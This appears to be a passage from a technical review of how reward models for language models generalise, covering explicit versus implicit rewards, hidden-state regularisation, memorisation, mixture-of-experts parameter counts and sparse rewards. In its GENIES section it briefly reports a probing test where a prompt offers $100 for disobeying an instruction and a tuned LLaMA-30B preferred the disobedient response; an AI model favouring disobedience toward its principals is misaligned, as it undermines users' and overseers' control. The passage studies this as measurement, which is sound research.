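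Their own explanation comes from following one training step. Suppose the hidden states stay fixed and only the final layer learns. After a step on one preference pair, the explicit reward of some other response changes by

η g ⟨h(other), h(preferred) − h(rejected)⟩

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair badly. Say the preferred response has hidden state (1, 0) and the rejected one (0, 1). A paraphrase of the preferred response, with hidden state (0.9, 0.1), has an inner product of 0.8, so its reward rises. A paraphrase of the rejected response, at (0.1, 0.9), has −0.8, so its reward falls. The wording matters only through the hidden states, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

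For an implicit model, the step compares every token of the other response with every token of the training responses. It multiplies the similarity of each pair of hidden states by a coefficient:

ρ = (1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − p(other token in the training context) − p(training token in the other context) + overlap

The overlap is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. Suppose the preferred response begins with "Yes", and both contexts give "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 0.5 each. The overlap is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the other response also begins with "Yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If it begins with "Sure", ρ is −0.5. Training on "Yes" therefore lowers the reward for "Sure", even though the two mean the same thing, because probabilities must sum to one and "Sure" was the main alternative.

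In the extreme case, every training response is a single word. The output layer has a separate row of weights for each token, and training changes only the rows for tokens that occur in the training pairs. Two unseen tokens keep their initial relative probabilities, so their implicit rewards are always tied and accuracy on them stays at exactly 50%. The explicit model can still rank them correctly if their hidden states are well arranged.

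Razin and colleagues then dropped the assumption of fixed hidden states and trained whole models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses always expressed agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, which is far below chance. The implicit models had therefore learned to rank paraphrases backwards, as expected from negative coefficients.

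Ordinary preference data give a less one-sided picture. These are average accuracies over six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
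| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row shows a 47-point gap between reward models with the same base models, data and loss, although their accuracy on held-out pairs was the same. But in the third row the implicit models are ahead by ten points. The token analysis explains why explicit models handle new wording better, but not why implicit models do better on a new subject, which Razin and colleagues leave open. Lin and colleagues left code and reasoning to later work, which may be why they found such a consistent advantage for explicit models.

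### Keeping a text-generation loss

If an explicit reward model generalises through its hidden states, then training that damages them should hurt accuracy on new preference data. The scoring layer starts with random weights, so its first corrections can push the hidden states in directions that have little to do with quality. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, propose keeping the base model's output layer next to the scoring layer and training both on the same hidden states:

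total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

Yang and colleagues call the result GRM, for generalizable reward model. The constant α sets the balance between the two losses. The text-generation loss regularises the model because the hidden states have to remain good enough for writing text. The simplest version of this loss, which only raises the probability of the preferred response, is also the most reliable. Yang and colleagues derive this loss by imagining a policy that tries to exploit the reward model. However, the derivation ties the reward to the policy by a formula that the actual method relaxes, so the case for GRM rests mainly on its results.

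The reward models were trained on 40,000 or 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. They were then tested on new preference data from HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chat answers.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
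| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three ordinary models combined | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Three ordinary models combined | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

When trained on 40,000 pairs, GRM scores higher than an ordinary reward model by 2.7 points on held-out pairs, 8.4 on HHH-Alignment and 3.9 on MT-Bench. With 400,000 training pairs, the gains shrink to 1.1, 6.4 and 2.2. On HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs also beats an ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. The combination of three models stores three times as many parameters, but it beats GRM in only one of the six comparisons, by 0.3 points.

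GRM also changes how much model size appears to matter. On RewardBench, with a linear scoring layer for GRM, the averages were:

| Base model | Ordinary, 40,000 pairs | GRM, 40,000 pairs | Ordinary, 400,000 pairs | GRM, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 64.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.2 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 79.5 |

With 40,000 pairs, the 2B GRM scores higher than the ordinary 7B model. The 7B model leads the 2B model by 3.7 points with ordinary training and by 8.8 with GRM. Comparing only ordinary reward models on this small dataset would therefore show less than half of the lead that the larger model has with GRM. Some of that lead may come from Mistral's training rather than its size.

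The ten-point gain for Mistral probably overstates GRM's benefit. About six of those points come from the reasoning section, where the ordinary model scored 57.9 and GRM scored 82.5. Scores on that section were erratic. Label smoothing, a standard technique that penalises overconfident predictions, scored 79.7 there without a text-generation loss, and another common modification of the loss scored 43.6.

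Yang and colleagues also used 7B reward models, trained on 20,000 pairs, to pick the best of up to 405 responses. A gold reward model, a fixed stand-in for human judgement, scored the picks. GRM's picks reached about 1.5 and the ordinary model's about 0.5, on a scale that starts at zero for a single response.

### Training on text without labels

GRM adds a text loss to training on labelled preference data. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use no preference labels. They cut web pages about mathematics into passages of 1,536 tokens, and treat the first 512 tokens of each as the prompt and the rest as the preferred response. The rejected responses are the continuations of other passages in the same training batch. The loss is Bradley-Terry, with a small penalty on large scores.

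The training set has 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 passages. In a batch of 32, each prompt has one true continuation and 31 false ones, so the set yields over 200,000 comparisons. A Llama 3B model trained this way gained up to 7.7 points overall on RewardBench 2, with gains of 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, which the web pages hardly covered.

These gains are relative to the same model with an untrained, random scoring layer, which averaged about 26% over five random seeds, close to chance. After training, the 3B model reached 36.2% and a 1B Llama model 33.2%. The 1B Llama model in Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on curated preference pairs, scored 64.3%. Training on web text can therefore improve how well a reward model judges quality in new subjects, but much less than training on good preference data can.

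Details of the recipe mattered a great deal at a fixed size:

| Change to the recipe for the 3B model | Best gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | +7.7 |
| Web pages from a lower-quality collection | +5.3 |
| Batches of 8 passages instead of 32 | +1.0 |
| Cuts only at the ends of sentences | +0.8 |

Cutting texts anywhere worked better than cutting them only at sentence ends (last row), although it seems the cruder method. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the false continuations. When cuts can fall anywhere, a batch often contains neighbouring passages from one page, so the false continuations are on the right topic. Cutting at sentence ends meant discarding many passages, so the false continuations came from unrelated pages and were easy to reject. All four figures are the highest reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

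Fan and colleagues then used a 7B Qwen reward model for reinforcement learning. The policy, a 3B Llama chat model, improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It reached nearly the same score, 41.9%, with the 8B Llama model from Skywork-Reward-V2. But it also reached 39.9% with the Qwen model before any reward training, when the scoring layer was random. Training the reward model on web text therefore accounts for only about two of the 15 points.

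### Separating capability from generalisation

A reward model can fail on new preference data because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because training did not bring that knowledge out. Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish these. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, introduced a measure that does:

elicitation = accuracy on the target after tuning on other data / accuracy on the target after tuning on the target

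The denominator is an estimate of the model's capability. Clymer and colleagues tuned the model on at most 650 target examples to avoid teaching it much that was new. Where a superficial cue revealed the answers, they used a version of the target data without the cue.

After training to judge answers to Python problems, Meta's LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Its elicitation, which is this accuracy divided by the accuracy it would reach if tuned on history, was 87%, which implies that tuning on history would have brought it to about 97%. For the 8B model that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the same ratio is 61.0 / 72.6, or 84%, though that comparison used far more than 650 target pairs.

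Claims about size need to separate a reward model's accuracy from its elicitation, the share of its achievable accuracy that it reaches. Suppose a small model scores 63% on new data and could reach 70%, while a large one scores 72% and could reach 96%. The large model has learned much more about the target and is nine points more accurate, but its elicitation is 75%, compared with 90% for the small model.

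Elicitation can also be misleading, because a low denominator inflates it. Random guessing on Anthropic Helpful, for example, would have an elicitation of 69% (50/72.6). Clymer and colleagues therefore also compute differential elicitation, which subtracts from the numerator the accuracy of always choosing the response to which the base model assigns the higher probability.

They built 69 pairs of training and target datasets. Some pairs involved a large shift, such as from one subject to another, from easy problems to hard ones or from English to Spanish. Others tested for a particular mistake. In one, the prompt offers the responder $100 for disobeying an instruction. After tuning on ordinary instructions, LLaMA-30B tended to prefer the disobedient response.

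Accuracy rose with model size on the large shifts but did not improve on average on the probing shifts. Larger models were more likely to make the same mistakes as the baseline that picks the more probable text. The pattern of successes and failures was similar at every size. Across the 69 shifts, the 30B model's accuracies correlated at 0.95 with those of the 13B model, 0.90 with the 7B and 0.74 with a 3B model from a related family. A test on a small reward model may therefore be a good guide to where a larger one from the same family will fail, at least within the tenfold range of sizes that Clymer and colleagues covered. The models date from 2023, and current ones may fail on different shifts.

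### How many weights to train

Reward models with the same total number of parameters can differ in how many of them are trained. Clymer and colleagues compared several methods on the same 30B model. Low-rank adaptation changes tens of millions of weights in a model of this size. Prompt-tuning leaves the weights unchanged and learns a few vectors to place before the input. Mass mean shift also leaves the network unchanged. It subtracts the average hidden state of bad responses from that of good ones to get a direction, then scores a new response by how closely its hidden state aligns with that direction.

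| Method | Accuracy when tuned on the target | Differential elicitation, 15 hard shifts | Large shifts | Probing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adaptation | 94% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Mass mean shift | 86% | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| Prompt-tuning | 84% | −1% | −6% | 9% |

Low-rank adaptation, the most flexible method, fits the target data best but generalises less well than mass mean shift to the 15 hard shifts. However, Clymer and colleagues chose those shifts partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, which puts low-rank adaptation at a disadvantage. On the large shifts, the two methods tie. Even mass mean shift was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 hard shifts. Prompt-tuning also trains few parameters but did worst, so the number of trained parameters does not predict how the three methods rank.

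Yang and colleagues found the opposite of what mass mean shift might suggest. They froze the base model and trained only a small non-linear scoring network on top:

| Test | Frozen base, 40,000 pairs | Frozen base, 400,000 pairs | All of the gain from unfreezing, 40,000 and 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | 63.9 | 63.8 | +4.9, +8.3 |
| HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 66.4 | +1.7, +7.0 |
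| MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.5 | +0.9, +1.7 |

Ten times the data did not improve the frozen model on held-out pairs, presumably because the small network had already learned what it could from the fixed hidden states. Classical bounds favour the frozen model because it has the fewest trained parameters, yet it was the least accurate on both new preference data and held-out pairs. GRM did better than both the frozen and the ordinary model by letting the hidden states change while limiting how they could change, and the number of trained weights is a poor measure of that kind of limit.

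Adapters may also affect how much of the training data a model memorises. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) cites several studies in which language models memorised less with adapters than with full fine-tuning at the same level of performance. The paper's reward models used rank-32 adapters with 22.5 million weights, about 2% of the total, and still memorised a good deal of their training data.

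### What reward models memorise

To measure memorisation, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a 1B Llama reward model 25 times, each time on a different subset of the same preference data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference this makes:

memorisation = average probability of the correct label when the pair is in the training data − average probability when it is not

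If the 20 models trained on a pair give the correct label an average probability of 0.95 and the five not trained on it give 0.55, the pair's memorisation is 0.40. A pair that every model labels correctly has a memorisation near zero, because even the models not trained on it get it right.

Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets, PRISM, which has 57,900 pairs with responses from 21 language models, and Community Alignment, which has 137,000 pairs with responses all from one model. They described every response by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' information about users and response models. They then fitted a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation from these features, and measured how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

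The strongest influence in PRISM was which language models had written the two responses. Users tended to prefer certain language models, and the reward models learned to recognise those models' style. When a response from a less popular model won, reward models that had not seen the pair usually got it wrong, and those that had seen it had memorised the exception. Similarly, the reward models favoured longer responses on unseen pairs and memorised cases in which the shorter one won. Some of the most memorised pairs in PRISM had one-word winning answers.

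Test data from the same source as the training data is misleading when a reward model relies on stylistic shortcuts. Held-out PRISM pairs come from the same 21 response models as the training pairs, so a reward model that recognises those models' styles will do well on them but may not do well on pairs from other models. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend leaving whole response models or groups of users out of the training data and testing on those.

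Community Alignment has only one response model, so the reward models could not use that shortcut, but they learned another. They did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models were given no information about users, so they must have learned the difference from the prompts and choices.

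Memorisation was also strongest, and least useful, for pairs in which users strongly preferred one response. These pairs gained the most from being in the training data. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so a model can reduce it by widening the gap on pairs it already ranks correctly. In PRISM, the loss also included a term based on the strength of each user's preference, which alone could have produced this result. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

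The reward models were trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped earlier would therefore probably see less memorisation. The features explain only 39% and 33% of the variation in memorisation, and they correlate with it but have not been shown to cause it.

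Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3B Llama model to see whether a larger model would rely less on these shortcuts. They used fewer subsets to save computing time. The larger model memorised slightly more, and its performance on unseen pairs barely improved. Response-model identity, strength of preference and length remained the main influences, with almost the same relative importance. They draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

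## Total and active parameters in mixture-of-experts reward models

To match a mixture-of-experts reward model with a dense one on size, a developer has to choose between total and active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, converted to a reward model, stores 30.2 billion parameters in total and uses 3.0 billion of them for each token. It should generalise about as well as a dense 30B model if total parameters predict generalisation, or about as well as a dense 3B model if active parameters do.

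### How routing works

In each layer of an ordinary transformer, attention passes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single network with several, called experts. A router, or gate, scores each expert by taking the dot product of the token's hidden state and that expert's weight vector. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

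Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the gate's scores for one token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The first two experts run because they have the highest scores. A common rule sets their weights at e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) = 0.27, so the output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. The other two experts do not run for this token, though the gate may select them for the next one.

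Routing therefore separates what a model stores from what it computes. Adding four more experts to this layer doubles the expert weights in memory, but each token still passes through two experts, and the only extra work is computing four more gate scores. The extra weights help only if the gate uses them. Without some correction, gates tend to send most tokens to a handful of experts, and the rest learn little. Developers usually add a penalty to the training loss:

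penalty = M × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where M is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ the average probability the gate gives it. With four experts the penalty is 1 when the load is even and 4 when one expert gets everything.

A reward score depends on many more weights than the active parameter count suggests. A reward model usually computes the score from the last token's hidden state, but that state includes information that attention has drawn from all the earlier tokens, each of which went through its own experts. If the gate picked eight of 128 experts at random for every token, a response of 100 tokens would use 99.8% of the experts in each layer. Real gates select some experts more often than others, so the true share is lower.

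### A bound that counts active parameters

Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives a bound in which the number of stored parameters hardly matters. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

expected squared error ≤ A^(−2β/d) + A/n + Lℓk ln(eM/k)/n

Here A is the number of active parameters, n the number of training examples, L the number of layers, ℓ the number of tokens in the input, and k the number of experts, out of M, that process each token. The target function has smoothness β, and the inputs vary in only d dimensions. The first term is the error of the best model of this size, the second is the error from estimating the active weights from n examples, and the third is the error from choosing which experts process each token.

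Each of the 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B routes every token to eight of 128 experts, and there are 1.4 trillion ways to choose the eight. Only the logarithm of this number enters the bound, so routing adds little to it. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the routing term Lℓk ln(eM/k) is about 1.4 million, compared with 3.0 billion active parameters. Doubling the number of experts to 256 would nearly double the stored parameters but raise the routing term only to 1.7 million, so by this bound the bigger model should need hardly any more data.

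The assumptions are restrictive. Training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution, the loss is squared error rather than the Bradley-Terry loss, all weights are bounded, and training finds the best fit to the data. The gate must also be able to divide the inputs suitably. Like the classical capacity bounds, this one is vacuous for reward training, since 3.0 billion active parameters and 7,000 pairs give an A/n of about 430,000.

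There is also reason to doubt that active parameters are the right count. The proof fixes one routing pattern, which leaves an ordinary network containing only the active weights, and adds a term for the number of possible patterns. But different texts take different routes. If a gate sorts prompts into 128 topics and sends each topic to its own expert with P weights, each expert learns from about n/128 examples. The error from estimating its weights is then about 128P/n, which is the stored parameter count divided by n. It is hard to see how P/n plus a logarithm could cover that error.

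### More experts for the same computation

Pretraining experiments give very different results. In the largest, *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 language models with 10 to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. They kept computation per token fixed by adjusting how many experts ran. For example, four ran per token when each was a quarter as wide as the dense model's feed-forward network. Adding more experts then raised the largest models' total parameters from 400 million to 6.6 billion, while their active parameters stayed at 300 million.

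In models with at least 50 million active parameters, loss on held-out text kept falling as total parameters rose, even when the experts together held 128 times as many weights as the model used for each token. Every model was trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, so adding experts did not add training data.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from dividing the network, by splitting the dense model's feed-forward network into two, four or eight parts that all ran on every token, with no new parameters. Loss got worse, so the improvement came from the added weights. Other design choices, such as mixing experts of different sizes or adding an expert that is always active, made little difference or made results worse.

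At the smallest scales, however, dense models did better at first. Those with 10 or 20 million active parameters beat every mixture, but the mixtures won when Li and colleagues trained the 10M models on 20 times as much text and the 20M models on five times as much. Extra stored parameters apparently help only after a minimum amount of training.

Li and colleagues' main results at the 50M scale favour mixtures. But when they trained a dense model and a mixture five times each at that scale to measure random variation, the dense model had the lower average loss, 5.38 against 5.70. They do not explain the discrepancy.

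Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, matched a mixture with dense models on both counts. The mixture had four experts and used two per token, and all three models had fewer than 25 million parameters and the same training recipe:

| Model | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Dense, same active parameters as the mixture | 1.6545 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.5788 |
| Dense, same total parameters as the mixture | 1.5608 |

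The mixture closed 81% of the gap in loss between the two dense models, so in this test its total parameter count predicted its loss better than its active count did. The remaining gap to the larger dense model narrowed sharply during training. But these models are tiny, and Li and colleagues found that results at about this scale depend on the amount of text.

### Why the theory and the experiments can both be right

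The bound limits the part of the error due to having a finite number of examples. Pretraining experiments measure the whole loss, which also includes the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose that adding experts lowers this remaining loss from 2.60 to 2.30 and raises the finite-data part from 0.10 to 0.11. The measured loss falls from 2.70 to 2.41, although the larger model generalises slightly worse in the narrow sense. A bound on the finite-data part can't rule out a large reduction in the remaining loss, and one of Zoubeirou a Mayaki's theorems allows the best achievable error to fall as experts are added.

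Zoubeirou a Mayaki also trained small mixtures and found both effects. When the layer held at most eight times as many experts as it used, loss rose with the routing term, as the bound suggests. With more experts than that, loss fell again. At four active experts, increasing the total from 16 to 64 cut validation loss from 2.73 to 2.37, which Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes to specialisation. Li and colleagues saw no initial rise in their larger models. The difference may again be due to the amount of data, since the theory paper's data-scaling runs used at most 800,000 tokens, while the smallest models in *Slicing and Dicing* were trained on about 200 million.

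Extra experts help a reward model's base model learn from trillions of tokens. Reward training then adjusts the model with perhaps a few thousand labels, and training the extra weights on so little data could hurt. A developer can keep the benefit and avoid much of the risk by freezing the experts and training only adapters on the attention layers, or only the scoring layer.

### A linear layer on top of a mixture

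*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured something close to that last case, though on a different task. It used probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's hidden states as input. The simplest probe multiplies the last token's hidden state at one layer by a vector of learned weights, as a reward model's scoring layer does, and leaves the language model unchanged. One task was to tell true statements from false ones that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the US armed forces a person served in.

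They report probe error, which is the chance that a random false statement gets a higher "true" score than a random true one. It is therefore a kind of pairwise error, although the two statements don't share a prompt. Among dense models of one family, error fell as a power law in model size, so the fitted line can be used to convert a mixture's error into an equivalent dense size:

| Mixture | Active, total | Dense line at the active count | Measured error | Dense line at the total count | Equivalent dense size |
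|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 3B, 34.7B | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.028 | about 13B |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 4B, 25.8B | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.056 | about 15B |

Wu and Wei conclude that both mixtures are closer to their total size than to their active size. This is true on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for a power law. But a developer who expected the Qwen mixture to match a dense 35B model would overestimate its equivalent dense size by a factor of more than two and a half, and one who used the active count would underestimate it by a factor of more than four. The Qwen line is also an extrapolation, because the largest dense Qwen3.5 model used to produce it has 9 billion parameters.

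Total parameter count predicts the ranking of models within these families fairly well. It correctly places the Gemma mixture between the 12B and 31B dense models, and the Qwen mixture above the 9B one. It fails for Qwen3.5-27B, whose post-trained version had a lower error (0.036) than the mixture with 34.7 billion parameters.

Across model families, neither total nor active parameter count helps predict generalisation. Wu and Wei tested four mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters each, and the models' errors ranged from 0.044 to 0.092. Kimi-Linear, which had the most total parameters of the four at 48 billion, had the highest error.

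Probes on true and false statements may also overstate the importance of total parameter count. The task depends on stored facts, where extra experts should help most. Many preference pairs depend instead on tone, length or caution, and even a much larger dense model often gains little on them. The test statements also came from the same source as the training data, so the results don't measure generalisation to new preference data.

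### Experts for tasks and for aspects of quality

Some reward models use experts differently. An early one, *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), is built from Qwen-1.8B-Chat and has two levels. A frozen classifier sorts each prompt into one of five tasks, such as roleplay, chitchat or text creation, and sends it to a reward model trained for that task. Within each task, five or six adapters score separate aspects of the response, such as empathy and conversational sense for roleplay. A small network then combines the adapters' outputs into one reward.

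Interference between tasks motivated the first level. A reward model trained only on roleplay pairs reached 56.7% on roleplay, while one trained on roleplay, chitchat and text creation together reached 52.0%. Mixed training also lowered accuracy on the other two tasks, by about three points each. All these accuracies are close to chance, and a 1.8B model may suffer more from mixed data than a larger one would.

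The model stores five fine-tuned copies of a 1.8B model, about 9 billion parameters in total, plus the adapters. A given prompt uses one copy, or 1.8 billion parameters. But each adapter changes the hidden states throughout the network, so the model must process the response once per adapter, which makes the computation closer to that of a dense model with 9 to 11 billion parameters.

Quan found that the full system agreed with human labels 6 to 8 points more often than the alternatives, which included a single reward model and ensembles of five. On roleplay, adding the adapters and the combining network raised accuracy from 56% after ordinary training to 68%. A version that omits the task level, and so stores only one copy of the base model, came second and also clearly beat the alternatives. The fivefold difference in total parameters therefore mattered less than the division into aspects.

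Even that division may not explain all of the improvement, because the adapters learned from extra labels for each aspect that the ensembles did not have. Baidu's Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, supplied these labels. The training and test pairs came from the same collection, over 98% of it in Chinese, so the experiment provides little evidence about performance on new preference data.

The term "mixture of experts" has an even looser meaning in reward models for other kinds of data. *PrefMoE* (2026) scores sequences of states and actions instead of text, and its experts are attention modules that combine the two. A gate blends the experts' outputs using soft weights set for each whole sequence. If every expert contributes to every reward, the active and total parameter counts are the same, and the model doesn't save computation the way a sparse language model does.

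### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM, a family of generative reward models that DeepSeek released in 2025, is a more direct test because some of the models start from mixture-of-experts language models. They write criteria and a critique before giving scores. The smallest has 16 billion total parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active, and the largest has 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active. A 27B version is dense.

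Sampling several critiques of the same responses and adding up the scores can improve such a model without making it bigger. On RewardBench, the 27B model with 32 samples did about as well as the 671B model. Using a second reward model to guide how the scores were combined improved the results further.

Repeated sampling can therefore make up for size, but in this case it reduces memory use while increasing computation. The 27B model needs a twenty-fifth of the memory, but 32 samples at 27 billion parameters per token take about 23 times as much computation as one sample at 37 billion active parameters, if the critiques are equally long. The two models also have different base models, so the match can't be attributed to parameter counts alone.

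Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, compared the 16B version with dense reward models, including their own Mix-GRM, on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE:

| Reward model | Total | Active | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 16B | 2.4B | 65.2 |
| RM-R1 from DeepSeek's distilled model | 7B | 7B | 67.2 |
| JudgeLRM | 7B | 7B | 68.8 |
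| RM-R1 from the Qwen2.5 chat model | 7B | 7B | 70.1 |
| RubricRM | 8B | 8B | 74.7 |
| FARE | 8B | 8B | 75.9 |
| Skywork, first series | 8B | 8B | 76.5 |
| Mix-GRM | 8B | 8B | 79.4 |

The mixture has the most total parameters, the fewest active ones and the lowest average score. The rank correlation with the average is 0.91 for active parameters and 0.18 for total parameters, so the active count appears to be clearly the better predictor. The pattern across subjects is also consistent with this. DeepSeek-GRM was 2 points behind FARE on subjective preferences but 7 behind on questions with a correct answer, where small dense models also tend to fall short.

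The evidence is much thinner than the correlation suggests. Only one of the eight models is a mixture, so a single weak model accounts for the whole difference between the two correlations. The 7B and 8B groups also differ in more than size. Both RM-R1 models come from the Qwen2.5 generation, while Mix-GRM starts from the newer Qwen3, and the training sets range from 30,000 to 2.5 million examples. The table therefore doesn't show that one extra billion parameters is worth about eight points.

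DeepSeek's own RewardBench score for the 16B model is also higher, at 82.9 rather than the table's 76.8. With that score, the model's average would rise to 66.5, still the lowest but by less than a point.

### The missing comparison

A proper test would train three reward models on the same preference pairs: a mixture-of-experts model, a dense model matching its active parameter count, and a dense model matching its total parameter count. All three would need the same pretraining data, and the test pairs would have to differ from the training pairs. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on reward models as of December 2026.

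The Qwen3 family would come close to allowing such a comparison, since it includes dense 4B and 32B models, close to the active and total parameter counts of the 30B-A3B mixture. If the mixture scored close to the 32B model on checkable answers but close to the 4B model on subjective preferences, no single "equivalent dense size" would describe it. The probe results on true statements would then apply to only part of what a reward model does.

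### Pruned and quantised reward models

Weight sparsity raises a different problem, because it usually comes from pruning a trained model to compress it. Quantisation also compresses a model, but it keeps every weight and stores each one in fewer bits. A quantised 8B model therefore has as many parameters as the original but uses perhaps a quarter of the memory.

Compression shifts the scores slightly, so it can reverse the ranking of a pair only when the two scores are close, as with the two answers about Schrödinger's cat whose scores were 0.01 apart. Average accuracy on easy pairs may therefore miss most of these reversals.

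Compression could reduce a reward model's accuracy more on new preference data than on data from the same source as its training set. Many pruning methods run the model on a sample of text and remove the weights that matter least for that sample. If the sample resembles the training prompts, weights needed only for other kinds of prompt will look dispensable. None of the experiments above compresses a reward model, so this is a hypothesis, but it is easy to test by scoring the same new preference pairs before and after compression and counting how many change order.

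## Rewards that depend on few features

Pruning makes a network sparse, but a reward can also be sparse, if only a few of the features a model could use affect which response people prefer. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the example of a phone buyer who may care about price, camera and interface but hardly at all about where the phone is made. If preferences between responses work the same way, a reward model has far less to learn than its size suggests. The number of relevant features might then predict generalisation better than the number of parameters.

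### What sparsity saves

Yao and colleagues study a linear reward, r = ⟨θ, x⟩, where x lists d features of a prompt and response, and θ has one weight per feature. The features stay fixed during training, as hidden states do when a developer freezes the base model. Only k of the d weights in the true reward are non-zero, and the developer doesn't know which. The error is the average squared gap between the learned and true score differences on the n training pairs.

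Without sparsity, the best achievable error is of order d/n, because the labels are noisy and fitting each of the d weights to them adds an error of order 1/n, whether or not its feature matters. A developer who knew the k relevant features could drop the others and reduce the error to order k/n, while one who has to find them can reach order k log(d/k)/n. The number of ways to choose k features from d is enormous, but the error grows only with its logarithm, as it does with the number of routing patterns in a mixture-of-experts model.

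Take 4,096 features, 40 of them relevant, and 10,000 pairs. Ignoring constants, the errors are:

| What the developer knows | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature may matter | d/n | 0.41 |
| 40 features matter, but not which | k log(d/k)/n | 0.019 |
| Which 40 features matter | k/n | 0.004 |

There are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose the 40 features, yet having to find them raises the error less than fivefold. Reaching an error of 0.019 without using sparsity would take about 220,000 pairs. Sparsity helps less as more features matter, and with 400 relevant features the error is 0.093.

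However, the constants are large. If the weights and the feature differences have length at most 1, the upper bound for the Bradley-Terry model is about 1,300 times k log(d/k)/n. That comes to 24 in this example, although the error can't exceed 4. The bound is vacuous here, like the classical ones, so the theory is better evidence of how the error scales than of how large it is.

### The l1 penalty

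Reaching the best rate means fitting a reward to every possible set of k features, which is not feasible. A practical substitute adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + β × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_d|)

This l1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force β, however small the weight is. A weight stays non-zero only if the preference data pull harder than β. A penalty on squared weights pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small non-zero weights.

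Yao and colleagues prove two guarantees for the l1 penalty, and neither requires the developer to know k. With β proportional to 1/√n, the error is at most of order √(k log d / n), or 0.18 in the example. If any change to the weights that falls mainly on a few features also noticeably changes the score differences in the training pairs, the error is at most of order k log d / n, or 0.033. This second bound is close to the best achievable.

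Suppose one feature counts tokens and another counts characters. The two rise and fall together in English training pairs, so the reward fits equally well with its weight on either. The condition fails, but the weaker guarantee still holds because it concerns only the training pairs. The choice of feature would matter on Chinese responses, which use far fewer characters for the same content. When the condition holds, the guarantee also covers the weights, and through them any new pair that people judge by the same true reward. Sparsity therefore has a requirement much like connectivity, since the training pairs have to distinguish the features that matter in the test pairs.

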